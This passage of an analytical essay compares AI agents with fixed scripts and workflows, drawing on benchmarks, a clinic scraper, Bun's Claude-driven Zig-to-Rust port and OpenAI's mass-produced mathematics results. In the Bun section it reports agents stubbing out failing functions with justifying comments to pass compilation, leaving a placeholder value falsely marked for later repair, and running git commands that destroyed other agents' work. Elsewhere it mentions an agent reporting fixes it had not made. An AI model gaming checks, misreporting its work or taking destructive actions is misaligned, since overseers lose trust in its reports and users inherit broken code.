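With small movements, the agent's advantage clearly grows as the model gets stronger. Replacing GPT-6 Luna with Fable 5.1 adds 43 points to the agent's score, but only 24 to SmartWay's and 21 to O2C-Nav's. With the two weakest models, the agent does no better than the workflows.

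The waypoint results suggest a different explanation. When the agent also moves by waypoints, it beats SmartWay by 18 points with GPT-5.5 and by 19 with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. (The lead with GPT-5.6 is 28 points, but the agent had a higher reasoning setting.) So letting the model direct the search helped GPT-5.5 about as much as it helped much stronger models. GPT-5.5 had trouble steering the robot a few centimetres at a time, which the workflows never required. Very weak models need waypoints even more. Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough for a laptop, went from 5% to 43% when it could only choose waypoints.

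The agent with small movements had less information than the workflows, because it saw one picture at a time and received no suggestions. Extra information therefore can't explain its lead with the strong models, but extra computation might. Zhou and colleagues report that the agent cost an average of $0.21 per route with Opus 5.5 and $0.68 with Fable 5.1, but they give no costs for the workflows. They found that the maximum reasoning setting raised an earlier model, Fable 5, from 68% to 78%, so more computation can produce a ten-point difference without changing who directs the steps. They also ran the workflows' released code, some of it from 2025, which may not make full use of newer models.

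The agent could change course, but its failures show that this advantage has limits. In one run with Opus 5.5, it failed on 18 routes. An AI review of the logs, which no human checked, attributed 11 of those failures to the agent choosing a wrong door or corridor and never undoing the choice. The agent stopped on its own in all 18 cases, with at least 400 movements left in seven of them.

### Collecting reports from one website

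At a Brazilian breast clinic, a doctor used to log in to a laboratory's website, look up each patient and download the reports by hand. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, built two systems to do this unattended. One was a conventional script with every click programmed in advance, and the other was an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, to operate the browser. They ran both systems on the same 69 patients twice, a week apart.

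| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions about which reports to download | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Wanted reports missed, out of 142 | 0 | 5 |
| Unwanted reports downloaded | 5 | 11 |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The script was more accurate, 13 times faster and about six times cheaper. Schulz and colleagues consider the two equally reliable at completing the job, and say that both downloaded everything for every registered patient. That second claim is hard to reconcile with the five reports the agent missed, all in the first round. But the difference in accuracy is small, and either system would have spared the doctor nearly all the work.

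This experiment holds the rules constant but not the model, because the script doesn't use one. Both systems used the same code to filter reports by date and keyword, and the agent called a fixed tool to save each file. The model only had to navigate a website whose layout didn't change during the study. It made a new decision at every click, although the correct click was nearly always the same.

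The script saved only about $22 across 142 reports, less than many programmers charge for an hour. Schulz and colleagues don't report how long either system took to build. The script needed four ways of extracting a file and a fix because it sometimes saved the wrong part of a page, while the agent needed custom tools and a carefully written prompt. If the script took even an hour longer to build, the agent may have been cheaper overall. At 100,000 reports, the script would save about $15,700, far more than an extra hour of programming would cost.

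### Fixed teams of agents

Some systems fix the steps at a higher level by assigning roles to several agents and setting the order in which they work. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six such teams with a single agent that could call a search helper. All used GPT-4.1 and had the same tools. They worked three times through a set of 3,302 tasks in mathematics, reasoning, reading, coding and following instructions.

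| System | Correct answers | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 23,700 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,000 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,000 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 33,000 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,700 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,700 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,600 |

Only EvoAgent, which searches for better prompts for its agents as it works, beat the single agent. It led in all three runs, but by about 100 correct answers per run, 65 of which came from one set of reasoning puzzles. The five teams with fixed roles all did worse than the single agent overall.

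They did help on some kinds of task. ChatEval, in which several agents discuss an answer, scored 22 points above the single agent on instructions with strict formatting rules, but used almost 14 times as many tokens. On competition mathematics, it scored 4%, while the single agent scored 49%.

One reason may be that a fixed discussion happens even when a problem doesn't need one. Fu and colleagues traced 371 school mathematics problems through ChatEval in one of the runs. ChatEval's agents changed 36 correct first answers to wrong ones and corrected only six wrong ones. A coded rule that skipped the discussion when the first answer passed a check would have preserved some of those correct answers.

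The researchers also used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require searching the web and reading files. In a single run, Jarvis, whose controller plans the subtasks for each question, answered 46.7% correctly, compared with 37.6% for the single agent. EvoAgent lost its advantage, answering 36.4% correctly. With a different model, Qwen3-32B, all six teams did worse than the single agent.

Claude Code, using GPT-4.1 and creating its own helper agents during the run, answered 66.7% of the GAIA questions correctly. It used about 53,000 tokens per question, compared with the single agent's 460,000. On the hardest level, it got 18 of 26 questions right, and the single agent got five. The difference may not come only from letting a model organise the work, because Claude Code also had its own tools and different limits. The single agent had to stop after 15 steps, plus ten for each search. Because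 of these differences, the researchers present the result as a separate case study.

### Unequal computation and information

None of these four experiments gave both sides the same total amount of computation.

| Experiment | Same model? | Same tools and information? | Same computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research code | yes | no, the agents could inspect the folder | no, five attempts against 20 minutes |
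| Navigation | yes | no, the workflows had waypoints | unknown, no workflow costs |
| Healthcare reports | no, the script has none | mostly, including the filtering rules | no, but both costs are known |
| Teams of agents, main test | yes | yes, though roles limited some tools | no, but the tokens are known |

Fu and colleagues come closest. They set the same step limit for each agent run, but a team could start many runs and so use far more tokens.

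Unequal computation is less of a problem when the winner used less, because extra computation then can't explain the result. This was true of the healthcare script, and of the single agent when it beat ChatEval and LLM-Debate. The single agent also beat Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen, but they used between a third and half as many tokens as it did. For the two experiments in which agents beat fixed systems, on research code and navigation, the published results don't include enough detail to determine whether the agents used less computation.

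Agents often cost more because they read the same material repeatedly. *From Intent to Improvement* (2026) compares three systems that search for training data, all using the same model. A system with a limited set of operations, which reads each dataset's description at most once, cost $19.86 for 200 searches. Claude Code cost $48.78 and Codex $112.40, partly because they reread descriptions. Claude Code was still slightly faster than the limited system.

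Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran a better test of hand-written steps in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*. They spent about six weeks building fixed workflows for 19 varied tasks, then gave an agent the same tools and the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1. On MedAgentBench, a set of jobs involving patient records, the workflow scored 87% and the agent 69%, at almost identical costs of $0.64 and $0.65 per hundred tasks. On questions about company finances, the workflow scored 75% and the agent 32%, and the workflow cost about an eighth as much.

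The agent scored one to nine points higher on four sets of reasoning puzzles but cost two to four times as much. On two of those sets, a single model call with no tools beat both systems and cost less than either. Across all 19 tasks, Kumar and colleagues found the fixed workflows generally cheaper and more accurate. However, they had tuned those workflows on practice examples, and tools built for a workflow may work better in a set order than when an agent chooses the steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 is also well behind the best models of late 2026.

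*Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026) controls the budget more strictly by allowing a single agent as many turns on each task as a multi-agent workflow had. The workflow still outperformed the agent by about 7% to 12% with each of five models, from the small Qwen3.5-4B to GPT-5.6 Luna, though the gain did not rise steadily with the model's strength. This is evidence that dividing up the work can help. It provides little evidence about steps that a programmer fixed in advance, because the system builds the workflow and repairs it during the run. An agent may also stop before it has used all its turns, so equal limits don't guarantee equal use.

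Agents may make poor use of very large budgets too. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracks four agent systems as their budgets rise from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Their work keeps improving, but each tenfold increase eventually brings a smaller gain. Past a certain point, starting a new, independent session gains more than extending the old one, and a script can start the new session.

### How much the items vary

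These experiments broadly support the idea that agents are worth their cost when the steps differ from item to item. The agents did well on the broken scripts, which each had different faults, and on the buildings, which each had a different layout. On the laboratory website, which needed the same clicks for every patient, the agent was slower and more expensive but no more accurate.

Agents seem to help when the next step depends on a fact that nobody can supply, or write code to fetch, before the run starts. Difficulty matters less than one might expect. On research code, agents gained the most on the easiest faults, because fixing them depended on information missing from the prompt. Patients' reports also vary, but a programmer could specify in advance where to find each one.

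The puzzle sets don't fit this pattern well, because the agent had a small lead even though their questions are fairly uniform. Customer support fits it only loosely. *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) tests a system in which a program specifies the agent's behaviour. The system completed 82% of 114 telephone support tasks, while an ordinary agent using the same model completed 61%. On 50 airline tasks, both completed 68.5%. Telephone faults may follow set procedures more closely than airline customers' requests do, but other differences between the two task sets could also explain the result.

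Most jobs contain both routine items and exceptions, and a system can handle them differently. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 reports to collect, and the script can handle 95% of them and detect its own failures. Running the script on everything costs $30, and sending the 50 failures to the agent adds about $9. The total is about $39, compared with $187 for using the agent on every report. At these prices, trying the script first is cheaper whenever it can handle more than about 16% of the reports.

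Without the agent, a person would have to handle the 50 exceptions. At five minutes each, that would take more than four hours, so $9 is cheap if the agent can do them. This benefit would be hard to see in an average over all 1,000 reports, because the agent adds nothing to the other 950.

Companies can also move work from agents to code as they learn which steps recur. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a system that runs computer services and extracts fixed procedures from records of earlier agent runs. An agent uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens on a problem, while a finished procedure calls no model. Kumar and colleagues similarly had a model write workflows from examples of successful runs, which reduces the setup work that makes pipelines expensive.

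An agent can do better than a script when conditions change. If the laboratory redesigned its website, the script might fail for every patient at once, while an agent might find the new buttons without help. Schulz and colleagues could not test this because the layout stayed the same throughout their study. Even after a redesign, the clinic might need the agent only until somebody repaired the script.

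## Bun's change of programming language: a fixed script that runs agents

A script can also direct a whole job and start agents for the parts that vary. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used this arrangement to move Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated all 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, using model calls worth about $165,000 at list prices.

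Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, employs Sumner, and sells both the model and the tool he used. Most of the public detail comes from Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), which is not an independent account but is unusually frank about what went wrong.

Sumner moved Bun from Zig to Rust because of memory bugs. In Zig, programmers must write the code that releases each piece of memory. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory, and if they release a piece twice or too early, the program can crash. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the mistakes behind Bun's crashes. Sumner wanted to change as little else as possible, so each Zig file became a Rust file with much the same structure.

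### Who holds the plan

The tool is a Claude Code feature that Anthropic calls dynamic workflows. The user describes a job, Claude writes a JavaScript program for it, and Claude Code runs that program in the background. One command in the program starts a subagent, another runs a subagent for every item in a list, and the rest is ordinary loops and conditions.

Claude can also coordinate subagents itself, without a script. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes the two approaches by "who holds the plan". When Claude coordinates, it decides turn by turn what to start next, and every result adds to the text it has to read. In a dynamic workflow, the script holds the loops, branches and intermediate results, and Claude receives only the final answer.

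"Dynamic" in the name means that Claude writes a new script for each job, but the script is fixed once it starts. Claude Code stops the script from reading the clock or generating random numbers, so that an interrupted run can repeat the same requests and reuse the answers it already has. By the Hugging Face test, the script is a pipeline written by an AI. The subagents are agents, since each one chooses what to read, what to change and when it has finished. TDFlow and Buttercup also have outer code that runs agents, but people wrote that code.

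Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) explains that a single agent struggles with long jobs because it may stop early (after 35 of 50 items, for example), judge its own work too kindly, or lose track of its instructions. The paper doesn't measure these problems, but the size of Bun's port is itself a good reason to coordinate the agents with a script. Bun had 1,448 Zig files, and four subagents worked on each, for a total of 5,792 runs. If each run reported back in 500 tokens, a coordinating agent would have to read nearly 3 million tokens. A loop in code doesn't have to read the reports, and it doesn't skip files.

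Claude Code can run the same subagents under either design, so somebody could compare the two on one codebase with one model. None of Anthropic's accounts of the port includes such a comparison.

### One file, four agents

For each Zig file, one subagent wrote the Rust version, following a guide to translating common Zig patterns and a table of how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. Two more subagents reviewed the result separately, without seeing the first one's reasoning. They were told to assume the code was wrong and find out how. A fourth subagent applied the corrections, and the script went on to the next file.

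The code that Bun uses to start other programs had compiled without errors, but one reviewer caught a mistake in it. The code gave memory to a library, which would use it and release it a moment later. But Rust releases memory automatically at the end of a block, and this block would end before the library had finished. The library would then have used memory that had already been released, and released it a second time.

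Later stages used the same cycle of one writer, two reviewers and one fixer on different lists of work.

| Stage | Items to work through | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1,448 Zig files | two reviewing agents only |
| Compiling | about 16,000 compiler errors | Rust compiler |
| First runs | crashes, grouped by command | whether the command ran |
| Tests on one machine | failing test files, about 100 tests files run at a time | Bun's test suite |
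| Tests on all systems | 972 failing test files at the start | the same suite on six platforms |

After the translation, the next work items came from failed checks. In the compiling stage, for instance, the compiler ran on one part of the program and saved the errors to a file, and the subagents fixed them. The script then repeated this for the other parts.

The translation stage probably needed agents least. Each agent had a file to convert, written rules to follow, and no permission to compile anything. A fixed pipeline could have made the same four model calls per file, much as Airbnb's did with its tests in 2024. The agents could also look up definitions in other files, which must have helped, but a script can fetch related files too. Fixing compiler errors and failed tests is a stronger case for agents, because the cause of a failure could be almost anywhere in the program.

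### Agents in each other's way

The first full run went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared one folder and used git, a program that records versions of code. One agent ran a git command that sets aside all unrecorded changes. This is normal when working alone, but here it also set aside the other agents' unfinished work. Another agent brought stored changes back, and then a command was run that deletes anything unrecorded.

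Sumner had Claude edit the workflow's instructions to forbid those commands and any other git command that did more than record a specific file, because giving every agent its own copy of the project would have filled the disk. The instructions also banned compiling and other slow commands. The agents then worked without disrupting each other, but too slowly, so he divided the job among four copies of the project with 16 agents in each.

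Agents that can run commands can damage each other's work, and the risk grows with the number that share a folder. Asana avoided this problem by giving each of its four agents a separate copy of the code. Batch inference can't fail this way, because its requests only return text.

How much freedom agents can have also depends on how long their tools take to run. Sumner banned the Rust compiler during translation because it takes minutes to run. Anthropic's guide to large code migrations describes another port, in which Mike Krieger of Anthropic moved a program from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Krieger let agents run the compiler in every loop because it could check a unit of code in seconds.

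The agents failed in a different way when Sumner asked for all the parts of Bun to compile. They replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled but did nothing, and wrote long comments to justify these workarounds. The script could have kept counting down compiler errors all night without detecting this. Sumner added a rule telling reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

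Some of Bun's tests start about 10,000 processes or use up all the machine's network connections, so written instructions were not enough and the project needed limits that the operating system enforced. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times, but Sumner, unlike the teams in the AI Cyber Challenge, was allowed to step in.

### Where the speed came from

The script ran the agents in parallel. At the peak, the 64 agents together wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute, or roughly 20 each. If all 64 had worked for the full 11 days, one agent would have needed 704 days to do the same work. The true figure is lower because fewer agents ran at some stages and a slow disk sometimes stopped everything for minutes. But a single agent could easily have needed many months, and Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

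The script could hand out 16,000 errors, but the agents had to work out the fixes, which nobody could have written in advance. A retry loop of plain model calls might also have fixed many of the errors, so the port doesn't show how much the agents' freedom to search helped.

They were also expensive. The port used 690 million output tokens, or about 680 for every line that Sumner merged. A line of code seldom takes more than 20 tokens, so nearly all the output must have been reasoning, reviews and code that later versions replaced. The agents also read about 113 tokens for every one they wrote. More than 90% of what they read was stored from earlier calls, which costs much less than new text.

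The compiler and the test suite made it possible to accept most of this work without a person. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked on the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, they made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Reading the million new lines would have taken 168 hours even at 100 lines a minute, which is far too fast for a proper review.

Claude also saved setup work by writing the scripts. Sumner used about 50 workflows and says that without the feature he would have had to build his own system for running the agents. If each script had taken half a day to write by hand, all 50 would have taken 25 working days, longer than the whole port. A company could save this work even if the finished script started no agents.

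### Was it unattended?

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig into Rust. The resulting guide was about 600 lines long, according to Gergely Orosz in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Claude then ran a workflow to work out the memory table, and Sumner read through the guide and the table.

According to Anthropic's migration guide, the next step was a trial on three files. One agent translated them using the translation guide, and another translated them as an experienced Rust programmer would. A third compared the results and proposed new rules. The trial exposed two serious problems before they could spread to 1,448 files.

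For most of the 11 days, Sumner monitored the workflows, read their output and had Claude change the loops when something went wrong. He doesn't say how many hours this took. Eight hours a day would come to 88 hours, or under four minutes per file, compared with about 6,000 hours for three engineers over a year. Anthropic's guide advises putting the human hours at the beginning and describes most of what follows as "queues burning down", but Sumner's three-hour discussion would be only a small part of the 88 hours.

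Individual workflows did run without Sumner. Orosz reports that agents fixed compiler errors from midnight to 11:30 one morning while the team slept. The project's log has 960 commits, or recorded sets of changes, between midnight and six that night. It has none between six and eight, and the busiest hour of the whole port was from ten to eleven. Sumner blames the slow disk for the uneven pace, though the agents may also have been idle until someone woke up.

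The workflows ran mostly unattended, but the port as a whole did not, because Sumner chose which workflow to run next. Within a workflow, code chose the next file and an agent chose the next command. For example, when Sumner split the program into about 100 parts, many of them depended on each other in circles, which Rust does not allow. He had Claude run one workflow to decide where the code should go and another to move it. Airbnb's engineers did similar work between runs of their pipeline, which did not use agents.

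Krieger did more of this work between runs. He ran the whole migration, revised the rules and the workflow, threw away the output and ran it again, keeping only the third result. He had no ready-made test suite, so Claude wrote a script that compared the old and new programs in seven realistic situations. Claude later designed a larger set of tests and ran it four nights in a row, fixing what failed. This was closer to unattended work, but the program was also smaller and had fewer users.

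### What the tests missed

Sumner merged the Rust version on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six platforms. By early July, he had counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixed. In one benchmark, 2,000 repeated builds used 609 megabytes of memory instead of 6,745. Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the program.

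The port also introduced 19 known regressions (things that stopped working), all of which Sumner says the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Bun's Zig code had a necessary step inside an "assert", a statement that checks an assumption. The translation used Rust's debug version of assert, which is left out of the finished program along with any code inside it, so Bun worked in test builds but failed for some users.

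Another regression came from a placeholder. An agent had set a limit to 64 where the original used 2,048, and commented that a later stage would put in the real value, but none did. Bun could then handle only 270,272 long filenames instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded the lower number.

Both mistakes got past two reviewers and the tests. If each reviewer missed 20% of mistakes independently, only 4% would get past both. But the reviewers and the writer were copies of the same model, so they are likely to overlook some of the same things, even though separate contexts keep the writer's reasoning from swaying the reviewers.

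Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, made a broader objection the day after Sumner's post. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust the old tests to check a million lines of unreviewed code when they had failed to catch the bugs Sumner was complaining about. This is a reasonable objection, because passing the tests shows only that the new version behaves like the old one in the cases they cover, and the 19 regressions show that they missed some. The Rust compiler adds a check that the Zig version never had, but only for certain kinds of mistake.

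Calling the port "unreviewed" is too strong, however. *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), a report on a Russian Linux site, fairly concludes that the port was checked, though nobody reviewed it line by line in the traditional way. Sumner's post says that he checked whether the reviewing agents were catching real differences and read a lot of the Zig and Rust code side by side. After the merge, the team also ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began testing Bun's parsers continuously with generated input. By July, that testing had run the parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed.

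Sumner reports that the team skipped or deleted no tests. According to heise's *AI Porting*, a German news report from the week of the merge, critics complained that some old tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Both statements can be true, and some of the changes may have been reasonable. One test expected Bun to give an error on a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, and it failed because the Rust version could read the file. Anyone judging the port by its test results would still want a list of the changed tests.

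There is also a dispute about how much protection Rust provides. Programmers can mark parts of a Rust program "unsafe", which permits operations whose safety the compiler can't verify. About 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust are marked this way. Tero Piirainen, a developer who uses Bun, argues that this undercuts the reason for the move, and says in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the project "feels more like an Anthropic ad".

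In his July post, before Piirainen wrote, Sumner had said that 78% of the unsafe blocks were a single line, typically where Bun calls a library in C or C++. He expected the share of unsafe code to fall as the team tidied up. Zig had no equivalent marker, so nobody could search for the risky lines before the port. This is a reasonable defence of the port as a first step, but a mistake in an unsafe block can corrupt memory that the rest of the program uses, so the 4% of lines that are unsafe can cause a disproportionate share of the problems.

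Kelley also disputed the claim that the team had been fuzzing the Zig version (feeding it large amounts of generated input to find crashes), saying the team had told him the opposite on calls. Sumner replied on Hacker News with links to the team's fuzzing work, which commenters dated to November 2025. The two sides stopped talking around the time Anthropic bought Bun, so each may be right about a different period. Kelley's other complaints, such as that the 2% to 5% speed gains were also possible in Zig, concern whether the move was worthwhile and have little bearing on how well the agents carried it out.

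Kelley also has an interest, since Zig lost its best-known user and its foundation lost a $60,000 annual donation. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port as careful engineering, citing the trial run, the reviews and the use of compiler errors as a task list. It describes the method accurately, but a careful method can still leave bugs.

Willison (2026) notes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Anthropic's employees don't pay for their tokens, so Sumner could start an uncertain experiment without asking anyone for $165,000. The year that three engineers would have needed isn't a real saving either, because Sumner says the team would never have stopped other work for that long and would have kept fixing the bugs one at a time.

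The first stable release came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Sumner had announced it for 7 July, and Piirainen lists several later dates that were also missed. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner and colleagues, 2026) describes many new features in the same release, so the port can't have caused the whole delay. Still, the 11 days of translation were only about a tenth of the time from the start of the port to the stable release.

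## Four thousand mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt

Bun's agents all worked on one program, where a mistake in one file could stop another from compiling. Open problems in mathematics are mostly separate from each other. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 of them, and on 6 October 2026 it posted 722 manuscripts by the model, with solutions or progress on 372. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that a single agent with a single prompt produced almost every result.

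Some of the results are major. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes one about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros lie on a line down the middle of a strip. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver of that strip, but the model's 199-page proof rules them out in a quarter of it. (A full proof of the hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.) But OpenAI says the October result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more computing than the others.

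### What is public about each run

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average for the computing behind each result, but much less about how the model worked.

| | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | about 4,000 |
| Prompts | the text of ten |
| Reasoning | summaries for the same ten results |
| Computing | about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking for the average result |
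| Tools the model could use | not in the announcement |
| Attempts per problem | not in the announcement |
| How OpenAI selected the results | not in the announcement |

Reporting the number of problems attempted is a real improvement on OpenAI's previous release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from the summer of 2026. That release put the cost of finding its solutions at roughly $2,000 in tokens. Willison (2026), who took this as the cost per problem, not for all ten, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success.

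For the October release, the model succeeded on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9.3%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 5.9% of the 4,000. In another 27% of the 372, the model solved special cases.

The three-hour average covers only the runs that produced results. If each failed run took as long as a successful one, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing for every result it posted, and about 51 for every full solution. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours of ChatGPT Pro costs between $100 and $1,000. At those prices, 4,000 three-hour runs would cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

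The amount of human work the release needed depends heavily on what happened in the other 3,600 or so runs. A script could discard runs in which the model reported failure, but if the model confidently presented thousands of wrong proofs, a person or another system had to find them. Claude Code made this kind of error when it reported success on three Java security flaws that it had failed to repair. OpenAI's average for computing excludes any time that its staff or other models spent rejecting bad proofs.

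### Was each run an agent?

Sending out the problems needed no agent, since a short script or a batch service could have done it.

It is harder to say whether the model was an agent within each run. Suppose the model has to prove that every number of a certain kind has some property. It may try a few small cases, look for a counterexample, then give up on that and attempt a general proof. It may then spend an hour on an intermediate result that turns out to be false, and start again from a different direction. Nobody wrote that sequence beforehand or could have listed its branches. The model also decided when the proof was finished. By the Hugging Face test, the model looks like an agent.

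But if the whole run was a single model call without tools, the system had only one step, in which code sent a prompt and received an answer. All the choices happened inside the model's reasoning. If those choices counted as agency, almost any use of a reasoning model would be an agent. A model that thinks for a few seconds about whether an old newspaper article is about sport or politics also chooses what to consider and when to stop. The word "agent" would then cover both the newspaper's batch job and Asana's coding agents, even though only the coding agents could open files, run tests and change course based on what they found.

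The better reason for not calling such a run an agent is that it receives no outside information. In the earlier experiments, agents helped most when the next step depended on information missing from the prompt. Mathematics problems are unusual because the problem statement and the model's existing knowledge can be enough to solve them. A long model call can therefore do work in mathematics that would need an agent in most other fields.

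OpenAI's model would count as an agent if it had tools like those used in a similar test on open problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes that test's set-up. Each model can run Python programs, use a command line and search the web. It gets four runs per problem and can write up to a million tokens per run, shortening its earlier work when that gets too long. It is an agent by the definition used here because it can test a conjecture on a million cases and choose its next step from the output.

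The length of the runs is a weak clue. Leech and colleagues estimate between 1 million and 20 million tokens per result. Anthropic's batch service limits a single answer to 300,000 tokens, so even the low estimate is more than three times that limit. OpenAI's internal model may have a much higher limit. If it doesn't, either code or the model must have divided the work into several calls, or several attempts must have run side by side.

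A retry loop is easy to imagine for about a fifth of the results. According to Leech and colleagues, 78 of the 372 are counterexamples, which disprove a general claim by giving a case where it fails. Code could test each candidate the model suggested, though not every counterexample is easy to test. A loop would be harder to design for a general proof, where the next useful question depends on which idea has just failed.

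A direct test would run the same model on the same problems, with the same number of tokens, in three ways: as one long call without tools, as a fixed cycle of drafting, criticising and revising, and as an agent with tools. Outsiders can't run this test because OpenAI has not released the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on closed models. OpenAI declined, saying it needed to keep evaluating its models on mathematics and other sciences.

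### Why a 9% success rate was enough

Most of the systems described so far would be useless if they failed nine times out of ten, because somebody would still have to process the insurance claim or fix the bug after each failure. In the human-time formula from the first section, this repair takes *r* minutes per failure. When a model fails to solve an open mathematics problem, nobody has to finish it, so *r* is close to zero and even a very low success rate can be worthwhile.

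This makes mathematics unusually well suited to unattended parallel work. A company can add another thousand problems to the list without giving its staff a new task for each one, provided it can easily recognise failures. It doesn't need to know in advance which problems the model can solve.

Review time, *v*, is a much bigger burden, but a program called Lean can greatly reduce it. Somebody writes the theorem and its proof as code, and Lean checks that every step follows from the ones before. The check doesn't depend on whether the author is reliable. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had Lean proofs for the main results of 300 of 719 manuscripts, or about 42%. The Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, put the share at about 45% in November. OpenAI had said it would keep adding proofs.

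That left about 420 papers without proof code in October. If an expert needed one week to check each, checking them all would take nearly 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. The model's computing time for all 372 results, at three hours each, comes to about 1,100 hours.

### What people still had to do

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, which left 719. By 10 October it had also repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues say that repairs are normal in new mathematics, and 17 papers out of 722 is only 2.4%. But these were the errors found in four days, and Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, quoted one person who suspected there would be more. A complete Lean proof can't depend on a wrong sign, so human checking matters most for the papers without such a proof.

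Even with a Lean proof, a person has to check that the statement matches the intended problem. Suppose the problem is to show that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the code mistakenly has "two odd numbers or two even numbers" in place of "two primes". Lean will accept a correct proof of this trivial claim. Reading a statement is usually far quicker than reading a proof, though. For the zeta function result, the statement is nine lines long and uses the definition in Lean's standard library, so there is little room for error.

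Lean can't check whether a result is new either, so it would accept a proof published in 1950. Someone who knows the field has to judge whether a paper contains a new idea or combines known ones, and experts may disagree. The zeta function paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together, which sounds modest, but the mathematician Frank Calegari called the theorem a strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis.

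Choosing the problems may need people less than it seems. With 4,000 attempts, OpenAI didn't have to pick only the most promising ones. Judging importance is also partly automated, since the results include 90 from a list of the "top 500" open problems ranked by AI models. But someone still had to decide that solving open problems was a good use of computing power, and to state each problem precisely enough for the model to work on.

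Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is more concerned about understanding. He expects that if mathematicians understood the clever ideas in all 372 results, they would find new uses for them, some practical. This work would begin after the results were checked. Aaronson acknowledges that people could leave it to AI models too, but he gives it as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics.

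### Proofs that depend on other proofs

Some of the papers rely on others in the release. A 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can determine if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two of the others. If each of the three papers independently had a 97% chance of being correct, the chance that all three were correct would be about 91%. Four other papers cite the zeta function result.

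This dependence also makes it less clear that each result came from one prompt, because a run that started without access to the others could not have cited their theorems. Perhaps one run produced several papers, or somebody added earlier results to later prompts. Adding them would still need only simple automation, like the newspaper's second batch.

In two other recent projects, nearly every part depended on another. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. In October, Axiom Math, an AI company, announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the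 building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to study symmetry, and the human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents directed by the company's staff wrote the computer-checked version in 24 days, according to the company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*.

The two kinds of work have different standards of success. OpenAI could solve 9% of its problems and publish the results. If Axiom had formalised 99% of the classification, the theorem would still have been unproved in Lean, because the missing 1% could have been essential. If a proof has 10,000 necessary steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, about 100 steps will fail on the first attempt, and the agent must fix all of them to complete the proof.

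Lean lets people divide up such a proof before any of it is complete. A programmer can state an intermediate theorem and put a placeholder where its proof should go. Other people or agents can then use the theorem while somebody else works on the proof. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, compares the mathematician to "a program manager who sets the architecture of the project" while contributors around the world fill in the placeholders.

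The agents still need to use the same statements and definitions. If one agent proves a theorem for finite groups and another relies on it for infinite groups too, their work may not fit together, even if both are careful. Coordination also keeps agents from proving the same intermediate theorem several times under different names.

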